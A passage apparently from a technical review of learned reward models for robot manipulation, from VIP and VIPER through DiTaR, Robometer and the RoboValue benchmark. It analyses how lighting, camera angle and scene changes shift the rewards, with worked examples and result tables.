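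Each reward is a difference between two distances, so without discounting, the rewards in an attempt add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. If a lamp flickers halfway through, the robot loses reward at one step and regains it later. A change that lasts for the whole attempt is more of a problem, because the goal image still shows the old appearance. Suppose that new lighting shifts every embedding by a vector of length 2, at right angles to the direction of progress. Moving from distance 2 to distance 1 earns a reward of 1 under the old lighting. Under the new lighting, the distances are √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 and √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, so the same movement earns only 0.59. If the shift instead has length 3 and points in the direction of progress, the embedding starts at distance 1 on the far side of the goal and moves to distance 2, so correct behaviour earns −1.

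VIP's training does little to prevent such shifts. Each clip's goal is its own last frame, which usually shows the same room in the same light, and training crops all frames of a clip the same way. The loss therefore rarely compares a frame with a goal that differs only in lighting. Training may do more to prevent shifts caused by camera angle, since a head-worn camera moves during the clip.

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in the simulated Franka Kitchen, using three cameras and goal images from the same simulated scene. On 8 of the tasks, VIP's reward for at least one camera correlated strongly with a hand-written reward, with R² as high as 0.95. A reward unaffected by viewpoint would correlate about equally well for all three cameras. But the camera angle can also hide the object, so this isn't a clean test of invariance to viewpoint.

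Even in an unchanged scene, VIP's distance to the goal doesn't shrink steadily. In recordings from a real robot, it grew in 24 percent of steps, compared with 32 percent for R3M, an encoder trained on the same human videos, and 44 percent for CLIP. This affects what a planner finds. When a planner in Franka Kitchen searched more candidate movements, its success rate rose to 44 percent with VIP but often fell with the other encoders, probably because a stronger search also finds more false positives.

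A year later, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, extended the method to text goals. They started from CLIP's weights and continued the training on 90,000 captioned clips from EpicKitchen, another collection of first-person videos. With a text encoder ψ and an instruction ℓ, the reward is

R = [cos(φ(oₜ₊₁), ψ(ℓ)) − cos(φ(oₜ), ψ(ℓ))] / (1 − γ)

LIV's loss adds VIP's loss for image goals to CLIP's contrastive loss, which pairs the last frame of each clip with its caption. Ma and colleagues prove that VIP's loss with a text goal becomes CLIP's loss when every video is a single frame repeated. LIV therefore keeps a weakness of CLIP, because relying on scenery that helps match a frame to its caption still lowers the loss. The weakness may be smaller in LIV because every clip shows a kitchen, so recognizing a kitchen isn't enough to identify the right caption.

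LIV can respond to the task state in robot videos, although its training videos included no robots. In one video, a robot lifts a hat higher than necessary before putting it on a bottle, and the distance to the goal grows during the detour. On other robot videos, the text reward doesn't follow the task. Ma and colleagues list the camera angle, the robot's body, the wording of the instruction and the size of the network as possible reasons, but they don't separate their effects. With a real robot in a toy kitchen, image goals gave a reasonable progress curve without further training, while text goals became useful only after LIV was trained on videos from that scene.

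In Franka Kitchen, a planner that used LIV's text reward succeeded 1.3 percent of the time before such training and 20.0 percent afterwards. When Ma and colleagues replaced the instructions with random ones, the rates were 1.0 percent before training and 0.0 percent afterwards, so the few successes before training hardly depended on the instruction.

The random instructions also exposed a spurious cue in R3M, which comes with its own language-based score. R3M reached 8.8 percent with the correct instructions and 12.1 percent with random ones. It had learned to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, which usually look more different. Its reward therefore favours any visible changes, including those a robot makes by knocking things over.

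### Likelihood of the next frame: VIPER

VIPER does without a goal. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward to the log-likelihood of each new frame under a model trained on expert recordings:

rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ)

The model first turns every 64-by-64-pixel frame into a grid of codes, 16 by 16 for scenes with a robot arm. It then predicts the codes one after another. The log-likelihood of the frame is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its 256 codes, so a code for a patch of tablecloth counts as much as a code for the cup.

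In a hypothetical frame, the arm and the cup occupy 16 codes and the background occupies the other 240. If an unfamiliar tablecloth lowers the log-likelihood of each background code by 0.1, the frame's total log-likelihood falls by 24. If a wrong movement lowers the log-likelihood of each arm and cup code by 1, the total falls by only 16. The correct movement on the unfamiliar tablecloth therefore scores lower than the wrong movement on the usual one.

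The penalty could be smaller in practice, because the model is also given the preceding frames, which already show the tablecloth. A model that has learned that tablecloths stay where they are can predict an unfamiliar one fairly well. As with similarity rewards, the penalty does harm when its size depends on what the robot does, and matters little if it is the same in every attempt.

In the video game Pong, the expert recordings contain only games in which the opponent has no points, so the model never saw another digit on that side of the scoreboard. When the opponent did score during policy training, the reward became noisier and the policy more erratic. Losing a point might justify a lower reward, but the digit stays on the screen for the rest of the game, through good moves and bad ones. When Escontrela and colleagues masked the scoreboard while training the video model, the policies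 became more stable and played better. Since the method and the game stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence that a spurious cue had harmed the policy.

Scenes in which nothing happens also tend to get high likelihood. For the arm tasks in RLBench, a robot simulator, the video model at first assigned high likelihood to a motionless arm, and the resulting policies rarely moved. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that neighbouring frames in the recordings looked too similar, because the arm starts slowly and the simulator takes many small steps. Using only every fourth frame helped. The reward can also fail to respond to small objects, such as the ball in the game Breakout, if the grid of codes is too coarse to represent them.

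VIPER's reward remained useful under one change of appearance. Escontrela and colleagues trained a model on videos of 23 tasks with one type of robot arm and 30 with another; 20 tasks were common to both. For a combination of arm and task that was missing from the training videos, the model still gave expert videos a higher likelihood than random movements, and a policy was able to learn from the reward. However, the training videos showed both arms, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how the reward would respond to an unfamiliar kitchen.

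### Uncertainty about the next frame: Diffusion Reward

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, noticed that VIPER's reward dropped markedly on expert videos outside its training set, although the behaviour in them was just as good. These videos presumably contained new movements as well as new images, so the drop can't be put down to appearance alone. Huang and colleagues replaced likelihood with certainty:

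r = −H(p(· | z_c)) = E[log p(zₖ | z_c)]

Here z_c stands for the codes of the last two frames, zₖ for a next frame that the model generates, and H for the entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are. The model is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. Its predictions tend to be similar to one another, and the reward high, after frames that resemble an expert recording, but they vary more after frames from random behaviour. On a standard measure of perceptual difference, generated frames differed by 0.017 after expert frames and by 0.060 after random ones.

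An unfamiliar background should make the model less certain and so lower the reward. But a new camera angle could raise the reward if it leads the model to predict confidently that nothing will move. The real next frame can't correct this immediately, because the calculation uses a frame only once it is in the past. Escontrela and colleagues had already warned that rewards from video prediction may draw a robot towards states where the model has little uncertainty, and Diffusion Reward directly rewards low uncertainty.

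How much a spurious shift in the learned score affects the policy depends on the rest of the reward. Huang and colleagues standardize the certainty score with the mean and standard deviation of the expert videos. On all but one task, they then weight it at 0.05 and a bonus for exploring new states at 0.95. The robot also receives a separate reward for success. The learned score, including both its correct signal and any spurious shift, is therefore only one part of what the robot optimizes.

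### Regression on progress: ReWiND

Training a progress estimator such as ReWiND, from 2025, is a regression problem. In its simplest form, the training takes a successful video of T frames and an instruction ℓ, and minimises

Σₜ (R(o₁, …, oₜ, ℓ) − t/T)²

so that the score climbs evenly from near 0 to 1. Rewound videos add falling targets. If a ten-frame video runs forward to the sixth frame and then back to the third, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and fall again to 0.3.

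The background in such a video is constant while the progress target changes, so it can't help the model predict progress within the video. Rewinding reuses the same frames in another order, which trains the model on direction but not on new lighting. When the lighting changes, the network's input features may lie outside the range it was trained on, and one can't tell from the formula whether the score will rise or fall. A likelihood tends to fall when the input is unfamiliar, but a progress score of 0.7 could come from either a familiar scene or an unfamiliar one.

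### Separating the task from the rest of the picture: DiTaR

Li and colleagues, who measured the lighting effects described earlier, built a reward model called DiTaR to reduce them. A frozen video encoder compresses a five-frame clip into two parts, V₀ for the beginning and V₁ for what follows. Two more encoders learn to divide between them the information needed to get from V₀ to V₁.

In the first stage, an encoder produces a small code z_irr, and a decoder D uses it together with the instruction's embedding e to reconstruct what follows:

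V̂₁ = V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, e)

If the instruction is "close the drawer", the decoder can already predict fairly well what the arm will do. The code has limited capacity, so it should store what the instruction leaves out, such as the swaying of the camera.

In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze the first encoder and the decoder, and they stop giving the decoder the instruction. A new encoder has to fill the gap with a second code, z_rel:

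V̂₁ = V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, z_rel)

To reconstruct the clip, z_rel must encode information from the video that the instruction provided before. Both stages minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that limits how much information the code can carry. The reward uses only z_rel.

The method encourages a separation but can't guarantee one. "Close the drawer" doesn't specify how many centimetres the drawer moves in a given clip, so the first code may well capture that detail for the decoder, even though it matters for the task. Neither code needs to store a fixed background, because it is already in V₀.

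A second network then learns how z_rel normally develops. Li and colleagues mix the code with random noise, and the network has to recover the original from the noisy version, the preceding frames and the instruction. Its mean squared error eₜ is small when the movement fits what it has learned. The reward compares the fit now with the fit four frames earlier:

rₜ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋₄)

Taking the difference itself gives some protection against changes of appearance. If new lighting adds a constant c to every error, both terms shrink by the factor exp(−c), and so does the reward. With c = 0.2, the reward becomes 18 percent smaller but keeps its sign.

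### What happened when the camera and lighting changed

Li and colleagues changed the camera and the lighting in their expert videos from Meta-World and a real robot. The table shows how much each reward changed, in percent.

| Change | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shifted, simulation | 24.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Camera turned by 8°, simulation | 28.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
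| Heavy lighting change, simulation | 19.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| Camera shifted, real robot | 4.2 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 60.8 |
| Camera turned by 8°, real robot | 4.3 | 34.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| Heavy lighting change, real robot | 1.6 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 10.2 |

DiTaR changed least in every row, but it still changed by a fifth or more in simulation. The other three were sensitive to different things, with VIPER changing most under different lighting and ReWiND under a shifted camera. DiTaR's results were much better on real videos, possibly in part because 95 percent of its training data was recordings of real robots.

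Li and colleagues looked more closely at the camera in ManiSkill, another simulator, where they compared DiTaR with ReWiND at five angles:

| Camera turned by | 4° | 8° | 16° | 24° | 32° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's change divided by DiTaR's | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Videos in which DiTaR changed less | 82% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

They produced these turns synthetically. When they rendered the same attempts from a second camera instead, ReWiND's reward changed by 18.5 percent and DiTaR's by 3.2 percent.

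In one button-pressing video, zooming the camera in by a factor of 1.25 lowered VIPER's reward for much of the clip and raised Diffusion Reward's. This fits their formulas, since VIPER scores the unfamiliar frame itself, while Diffusion Reward scores only the model's confidence. ReWiND's score still rose over time but stayed below its usual level. The mean rewards changed by 314.1 percent for VIPER, 33.5 percent for Diffusion Reward, 42.2 percent for ReWiND and 1.4 percent for DiTaR.

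The 314 percent figure is a reason to be suspicious of the unit, because a percentage of the mean depends on where the scale has its zero. If a reward averages 10 and a zoom lowers it by 1, the change is 10 percent. Subtracting 9 from every score turns the same drop into 100 percent without changing the differences between attempts. A log-likelihood has no natural zero for success or failure, so the columns of the first table aren't strictly comparable.

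Comparing each reward with itself avoids part of this problem. In Meta-World, DiTaR's reward fell by 22.2 percent when frames were shuffled locally and by 28.9 percent when whole chunks were shuffled. Turning the camera by eight degrees changed it by 28.3 percent, so this harmless change had about as large an effect as scrambling the video. The other rewards did worse by this standard. Diffusion Reward changed by less than 1 percent when the frames were out of order, but by around 40 percent under each change of camera or lighting. ReWiND fell by 15.9 percent when chunks were shuffled and barely changed when frames were shuffled locally.

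Repeated frames gave a clearer result. Li and colleagues duplicated frames in real-robot videos, some from the public Bridge dataset and some their own, so the images looked normal but progress on the task paused for longer. DiTaR's reward fell by 21.1 percent on Bridge and 26.4 percent on their own videos. VIPER's rose by 7.0 and 5.3 percent respectively, which fits the high likelihood its video model gave a motionless arm in RLBench.

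### Did spurious cues cause the other rewards to fail?

Li and colleagues trained policies on 12 Meta-World tasks and 4 ManiSkill tasks. In every run, the robot also received the simulator's own reward for success and a bonus for exploration. For the real robot, they scored the same 150 demonstrations with each reward model, trained a policy on each scored dataset and tested each policy in 30 attempts.

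| Learned reward | Meta-World success | ManiSkill success | Real-robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% | – |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Adding VIPER or Diffusion Reward gave worse results than adding nothing, and so did adding ReWiND in ManiSkill. The experiment doesn't establish that these baselines failed because they responded to irrelevant features, as they did in the first table. Li and colleagues list no changes of lighting or camera in their settings for the simulated training runs, so the disturbances that changed the rewards so much in the tests were probably absent when the policies learned. Cues that the robot controls, such as where its arm blocks the view, could still have contributed, but the tests didn't vary those.

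The methods also differ in their training data and in what they reward. VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND learned from expert videos of the simulated tasks, while DiTaR learned mostly from three large collections of real-robot recordings, with only 5 percent of its data from the two simulators. DiTaR rewards improvement over the last few frames, whereas VIPER rewards the current level. Li and colleagues found that DiTaR learned more slowly on several tasks when they rewarded the level instead.

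Diffusion Reward's poor result is especially hard to explain by a change of appearance. Huang and colleagues reported that it beat the best alternative by 38 percent on seven Meta-World tasks, and the alternatives included training on the success signal alone. Li and colleagues reused that study's training pipeline, but Diffusion Reward reached only 13.1 percent. The tasks and simulator version differ, but both studies used simulated tabletop scenes, so something other than an unfamiliar background probably caused the poor result.

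The best evidence for the two-stage separation comes from a version of DiTaR without it. Li and colleagues replaced the two encoders with a single one that learned to reconstruct the video without the instruction, and kept the reward formula and policy training the same. Success in Meta-World fell from 94.3 to 67.2 percent, about the level of ReWiND. The choice of representation therefore matters a great deal, but it is unclear whether this is because DiTaR's code is unaffected by lighting and camera angle. The comparison measured success rates, not the reward's response to altered videos, and the code might instead describe movements better. Training policies with both versions under fixed and then changing light would help to settle this.

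An earlier experiment comes closer to such a test. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, VLC, that starts from CLIP's encoders. Another network takes the frames so far and the instruction, and outputs a score S. Training combines a contrastive loss with a penalty of max(0, Sₜ − Sₜ₊₁), applied whenever the score falls during a successful video. For the test, they lowered the simulated scene's brightness setting from 0.3 to 0.01 and added random noise to every pixel. Policies did somewhat worse on two of six Meta-World tasks and about the same on the other four.

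The policies in this experiment got the positions of the gripper and the objects directly from the simulator, not from the dark images, so the disturbance could affect them only through the reward. DiTaR's policies learned from images, so if the light changed, it would be harder to tell errors in the reward from errors in the policy.

However, the robot also received a success signal with 50 times the weight of VLC's learned score. The learned score still provided a benefit that darkness could have removed. On six tasks missing from VLC's training data, policies had reached 72 percent success with VLC and 41 percent with the success signal alone by the same stage of training.

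Random image alterations during VLC's training may have made it more robust. In a separate development test, they raised its accuracy in identifying the successful video from 52.6 to 72.6 percent. How Alakuijala and colleagues process the score before passing it to the policy probably matters too. They subtract the first score of each attempt from all later ones, then rescale the rewards to a fixed variance. If darkness lowers every score by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the change, and if darkness halves the differences between scores, the rescaling largely restores them. The raw score could therefore have changed a lot without affecting the policy. A lamp going out mid-attempt would be a harder test, because the first score would still come from the bright scene.

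## Do large robot reward models keep their judgement in a new scene?

Several reward models from 2026, including RoboReward and Robometer, start from VLMs with billions of parameters and learn from robot recordings from many laboratories. A model trained on hundreds of tables and kitchens ought to depend less on any one of them. RoboValue, a benchmark from late 2026, tests RoboReward, Robometer and a dozen others on the same tasks with new surfaces, lighting and clutter.

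### RoboReward: grades for whole attempts

Lee and colleagues chose RoboReward's scale of 1 to 5 after an experiment in Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict one of three rewards: success or failure, progress as a continuous number, or progress in five steps. They then trained policies on each reward. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse. They chose five steps because people find these easier to assign consistently than continuous values.

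Most robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successful videos in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a cup on a plate, for example, the same video can serve as a failure for "put the cup in the sink". The second cuts the video short, perhaps while the cup is still in the air. The two methods produced 54,135 examples.

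As with the rewards learned from video, the background can't explain why the full video gets a 5 and the shortened copy gets less, because both show the same background. But neither method requires the same behavior to get the same grade when the wallpaper changes, so invariance to the scene has to come from variety in the recordings.

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes with grades checked by people. RoboReward-8B, the version with 8 billion parameters, came first of 22 models. Its mean absolute error was 0.665 grades, only slightly below the 0.691 of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The VLM on which RoboReward-8B is based has an error of 0.89 without it, according to a comparison in the preprint *Robometer* (2026).

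These errors are little guide to performance in new scenes, because the training and test episodes come from the same two collections, Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Robometer makes this criticism of earlier reward models in general, which were mostly tested on held-out parts of their training datasets, with familiar arms, camera angles or scenes.

### Robometer: comparisons between attempts

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on failed attempts as well as successful ones. For a successful video, the progress label can rise evenly from 0 to 1. A failed attempt has no such obvious label, because the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and pick it up again. But a success is still easy to rank above a failure, so Robometer also learns from such comparisons.

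The model is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. It takes an instruction and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames during training. After every frame of the first video comes a learned marker, whose internal state depends only on the instruction and the frames so far. Two small output networks, or heads, use this state. One predicts whether the task is complete. The other spreads a probability over ten progress bins, and the reward is the average

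p̂ = Σ zᵢpᵢ

where zᵢ is the centre of bin i and pᵢ its probability. If there is a second video, a third head predicts which of the two fulfils the instruction better. Training minimises the sum of the three heads' losses.

The comparisons need no new human labels. Some pair a success with a failure at the same task, and others pair a normal video with a partly rewound copy. A third kind pairs videos of two different tasks and gives the model the instruction for only one. The model should then choose the video that matches the instruction and predict zero progress for the other.

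This third kind could easily teach a spurious cue. If the two videos always came from different laboratories, the model could learn which tables go with which instructions and ignore what the robot does. *Robometer* therefore takes both videos from the same dataset half the time, to discourage reliance on "dataset-specific visual cues". When the developers removed all different-task pairs, the model ranked attempts in unseen scenes less accurately, scoring 0.560 instead of 0.643 on the scale explained below. This supports using such pairs but doesn't isolate the effect of the same-dataset rule.

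The training set has more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with human videos from Epic-Kitchens. In early experiments, training on Epic-Kitchens alone helped the model predict rewards for robot videos, but training on EgoDex, another collection of human videos, did not. The developers suspect that Epic-Kitchens helped because its backgrounds are varied and cluttered.

For their main test, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues recorded 976 trajectories in six scenes at three universities, none of them in any model's training data. They report VOC and a ranking score, Kendall's τₐ. For attempts of different quality at the same task, τₐ is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks wrongly. A score of 0.64 without ties means that 82 percent of the pairs are in the right order. The preprint gives the results for each scene:

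| Scene (university and robot) | VOC, RoboReward-8B | VOC, Robometer | Ranking, RoboReward-8B | Ranking, Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC, Franka | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| USC, Koch | 0.916 | 0.967 | 0.264 | 0.477 |
| USC, Trossen | 0.726 | 0.910 | 0.389 | 0.569 |
| USC, xArm | 0.914 | 0.980 | 0.347 | 0.750 |
| MIT, Franka | 0.899 | 0.945 | 0.396 | 0.572 |
| UT Dallas, SO-101 | 0.930 | 0.916 | 0.767 | 0.867 |
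| Average | 0.882 | 0.945 | 0.465 | 0.643 |

Robometer's VOC is above 0.9 everywhere, but its ranking score varies from 0.477 to 0.867. Without ties, that would mean 74 to 93 percent of pairs were in the right order. The ranking score is the better guide because a reward that only tracks elapsed time gets a perfect VOC. RoboReward is at some disadvantage on both measures because it has only five grades, which often produce ties.

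The VLM seems to matter for these results. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained a ReWiND-based network on the full million-trajectory dataset. Its ranking score in the six scenes was 0.01, about the same as guessing. That network used pretrained image features, so pretraining on images alone wasn't enough.

However, we can't tell from the six scenes how much a change of scene worsens Robometer's judgement. Its average VOC was slightly higher there than on held-out videos from familiar datasets (0.945 against 0.919). Unfamiliar tables presumably didn't improve its judgement, so the tasks in the new scenes were probably easier by this measure. Measuring the effect of the scene requires testing the model on the same tasks in both settings.

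### The same tasks in a changed scene

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. The tasks range from hanging mugs on a rack to packing a parcel, and the benchmark has 2,792 test trajectories. It includes a standard setting, a setting where a different robot does the tasks, and a setting where the same robot does them in a changed scene.

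The changes to the simulated scenes combine table and floor surfaces drawn from 500 materials, up to 20 irrelevant objects and one of 13 lighting set-ups. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues used two new tablecloths, one under cool light from the front and the other under mixed warm and cool light from the right. They added two to four irrelevant objects. The goals stayed the same, and the models got no extra training for the new conditions.

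The main measure is success accuracy, which is how often a success gets a higher final score than a failure at the same task in the same setting. It equals AUROC in percent, except that ties count as errors. Chance is 50 percent.

The first table shows models that worked zero-shot. Flora-Rewarder is a 27-billion-parameter Nvidia model fine-tuned on graded outcomes and on criteria for individual steps. The next four are general-purpose models that Liu and colleagues prompted to estimate progress. RynnValue predicts the time left until the task is complete, and TOPReward uses a VLM's probability of answering that the task is complete. LIV is the similarity reward described earlier.

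| Model | Standard | New scene | New robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 89.95 | 89.88 | 91.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 | 88.83 | 90.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.62 | 84.06 | 89.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.08 | 82.84 | 90.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.17 | 72.28 | 85.18 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.12 | 76.47 | 79.74 |
| Robometer | 81.29 | 79.14 | 85.42 |
| TOPReward-8B | 67.02 | 56.47 | 73.57 |
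| TOPReward-32B | 59.81 | 59.92 | 71.07 |
| LIV | 54.44 | 52.61 | 55.90 |

The accuracy of Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed in the new scenes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 28 percent of comparisons wrong, up from 17 percent. TOPReward-8B's accuracy fell by about as much, to near chance. LIV's accuracy changed little, but only because it was already near chance.

RoboReward scores below chance in both settings, with 31.31 and 26.81 for the larger version and 28.10 and 29.69 for the smaller one. Ties must explain much of this, since a success and a failure that both get a 4, for example, count as an error. If ties counted as half correct, the larger version's 31.31 would be between 31 and 66, and even 66 is well below Robometer's 81.

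### How much of the loss is due to the scene?

Because surfaces, lighting and clutter change together, the results can't show which of them misled DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Unlike surfaces and lighting, extra objects can hide part of the task or resemble the objects the robot should handle, so some errors may come from an image that is harder to interpret rather than from a spurious cue. Replaying the simulated attempts and changing one factor at a time could separate the effects of the three.

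RoboValue also scores different trajectories in each setting. Liu and colleagues describe the collection in detail for two tasks. One of these, in which the robot puts four pens into a holder, has 100 trajectories in the standard scene and 20 in each of the other settings. Only the standard scene includes attempts in which the robot tries to correct a mistake or inserts the pens in an alternative order. These attempts are probably harder to judge than clean successes and uncorrected errors, so the standard figures may be too low to serve as a baseline, and a new scene may impair the models' judgement more than the table suggests.

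The last column supports this suspicion. In both example tasks, the new-robot setting has the same mix of attempts as the new-scene setting, and eight of the ten models in the table did better with the new robot than in the standard setting. Compared with the new-robot setting, Robometer loses 6 points in the new scene and TOPReward-32B loses 11. Compared with the standard setting, they lose 2 and none. The new robot isn't a perfect baseline, because it moves differently and has its own cameras. But Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol lose less than 2 points by either comparison, so their robustness is the best-supported result in the table.

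Success accuracy tests invariance only partly, because a model's scores can shift between scenes without lowering its accuracy. Model A in the earlier cup example would get 100 percent in each kitchen, although its score for the same state shifted by 0.40 between them. RoboValue is a little stricter, because its new scenes differ from one another and it can compare a success on one tabletop with a failure on another. But it never compares a score from a new scene with one from the standard scene. An engineer who counts every score above 0.8 as a success can't tell from these figures whether that threshold will still work in another room.

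In Robometer's own six unseen scenes, the final scores of successful attempts averaged only 0.32 higher than those of failed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a change of room shifted scores by that much, an average failure in one room would score the same as an average success in another.

### Models that depend on a demonstration

Some reward models need an example of the task, or work better with one. Liu and colleagues gave each of these models one demonstration per task, recorded in the standard scene. ProcVLM, which breaks a task into steps, is fine-tuned on the demonstration. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine both estimate how much progress was made between two states. VLAC compares the robot's situation with images from the demonstration, and Robo-Dopamine uses reference images of states such as the start and the goal.

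| Model | Standard | New scene | New robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM-2B without a demonstration | 62.20 | 55.71 | 66.75 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 83.04 | 72.45 | 84.01 |
| VLAC-8B | 63.60 | 59.17 | 69.15 |
| Robo-Dopamine-3B | 73.77 | 61.73 | 80.45 |
| Robo-Dopamine-8B | 80.09 | 71.95 | 80.26 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B Preview | 86.36 | 79.88 | 86.99 |

All seven models that received a demonstration, including two not in the table, lost at least 4 points in the new scene. They lost 7.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the 13 zero-shot models that scored above chance in the standard scene. When the robot changed but the surroundings did not, none of the seven lost more than about 2 points.

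A demonstration shows its surroundings as well as the task, so the score can depend on those surroundings too. The picture of the finished pen holder also shows a particular tablecloth and lighting. When Robo-Dopamine compares an image from a new scene with this reference, some of the difference comes from the surroundings rather than the pens. VIP's goal images have the same weakness. ProcVLM doesn't use the demonstration during the test, but its weights have been adjusted to pictures of one scene. A single video can't show which of the features ProcVLM relies on will look the same elsewhere.

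ProcVLM is the best case for checking this explanation, because Liu and colleagues tested it with and without a demonstration. The results for success accuracy are inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points with a demonstration and 6.5 without one compared with the standard scene, but by about 11 points either way compared with the new-robot setting.

A second test gives clearer evidence. ProcVLM had to describe the robot's current step, and another language model scored how well the description matched the correct step. In the standard scene, the demonstration made almost no difference (24.2 out of 100 with it, 23.7 without). In the new scene, ProcVLM scored 18.1 with the demonstration and 24.5 without, so the demonstration from another setting made its descriptions worse.

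The demonstration is still worth using, because ProcVLM's success accuracy in the new scene was 17 points higher with it than without it. A demonstration recorded in the new scene might help more, though RoboValue doesn't test that.

The Preview versions of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 kept more of their accuracy in the new scene than the older models, especially in following progress. The 8B Preview's VOC fell from 0.93 to 0.91, while the older 8B model's fell from 0.88 to 0.77. Liu and colleagues link this to training on edited images that keep their original progress values. But they distinguish the released Preview weights from the later method built for unfamiliar conditions, so this training may not explain the improvement.

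### Videos that run backwards

A reward model can also test well in a new scene even if its output depends little on the scene or the task. To check for this, Liu and colleagues played successful videos forwards and then backwards as one sequence. If the robot puts a pen into the holder in the first half, the second half shows the pen coming out again. A correct score rises in the first half and falls in the second. Their metric, Cycle-VOC, averages the score's correlations with the correct order in the two halves. A score that rises throughout gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.

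Another measure, Memory-VOC, is the VOC on tasks in which the same view recurs, such as pressing a button five times. A model must remember the earlier presses to know how far along the robot is. The table gives each measure in the standard scene and then in the new one.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
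| Robometer | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.02 → −0.06 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| TOPReward-8B | 0.82 → 0.64 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.39 → 0.18 |
| ProcVLM-2B with a demonstration | 0.91 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.76 | 0.24 → 0.21 |

Cycle-VOC shows that TOPReward-32B is less robust than Flora-Rewarder, although the two look about equally robust by VOC alone. TOPReward-32B's Cycle-VOC is 0.26, averaged over the two halves of the cycle. If the first half scores about 0.93, as its VOC suggests, the second half must be near −0.4, so the model's score tends to rise while the robot's work is being undone. Its high Memory-VOC is no better evidence of robustness than its VOC, because a score that rises with time also gets a high Memory-VOC. The model keeps its VOC in a new scene largely because its score doesn't depend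 on the task state in the right way in either scene.

By contrast, Robometer handles reversals well, as expected from its training on rewound videos, but its scores are almost unrelated to progress when the same view returns. Of the models in the table, only GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder do well on all three measures, and both still do so in the new scene.

Even in the standard scene, every model had difficulty with errors and corrections. Liu and colleagues checked whether the score fell after an error, rose during an attempted correction and moved in the right direction once the outcome was visible. If the robot carried on without a correction, the score only had to fall and stay down. The best model, Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B Preview, got the whole pattern right in 39 percent of cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 33 percent. After a failed correction, Flora-Rewarder's score fell only 42 percent of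 the time.

The change of scene had less effect on how accurately Flora-Rewarder identified the moment of an error. Its estimate was off by an average of 25 percent of the video's length in the standard scene and 27 percent in the new one.

The order of the steps can also be a spurious cue. In one real-world task, the robot can put a cup, a teapot, a canister and tongs in their places in many orders. Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B Preview gave much more credit for placing the cup last than for placing it first, although the step achieves the same thing either way.

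### The same video with a different instruction

In the changed-instruction test, Liu and colleagues keep a successful video and change one requirement in its instruction at a time. In one task, the robot puts two slices of bread into a toaster and presses the lever. The altered instructions call for wooden coasters instead of bread, for the lever to stay up, for the slices to go beside the toaster, or for only one slice. A model passes if its score rises more from the start of the video to the end under the original instruction than under any of the four altered ones. A model that ranked the five instructions at random would pass 20 percent of the time.

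The first four columns below show how often the original instruction won against each type of change in the standard scene. The last two show how often it won against all four.

| Model | Object | Action | Placement | Constraint | All four, standard | All four, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 80.8% | 95.4% | 88.2% | 99.3% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| RynnValue-4B | 78.7% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 75.5% | 56.0% | 53.2% |
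| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0% | 89.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.5% | 94.2% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 50.2% | 45.2% |
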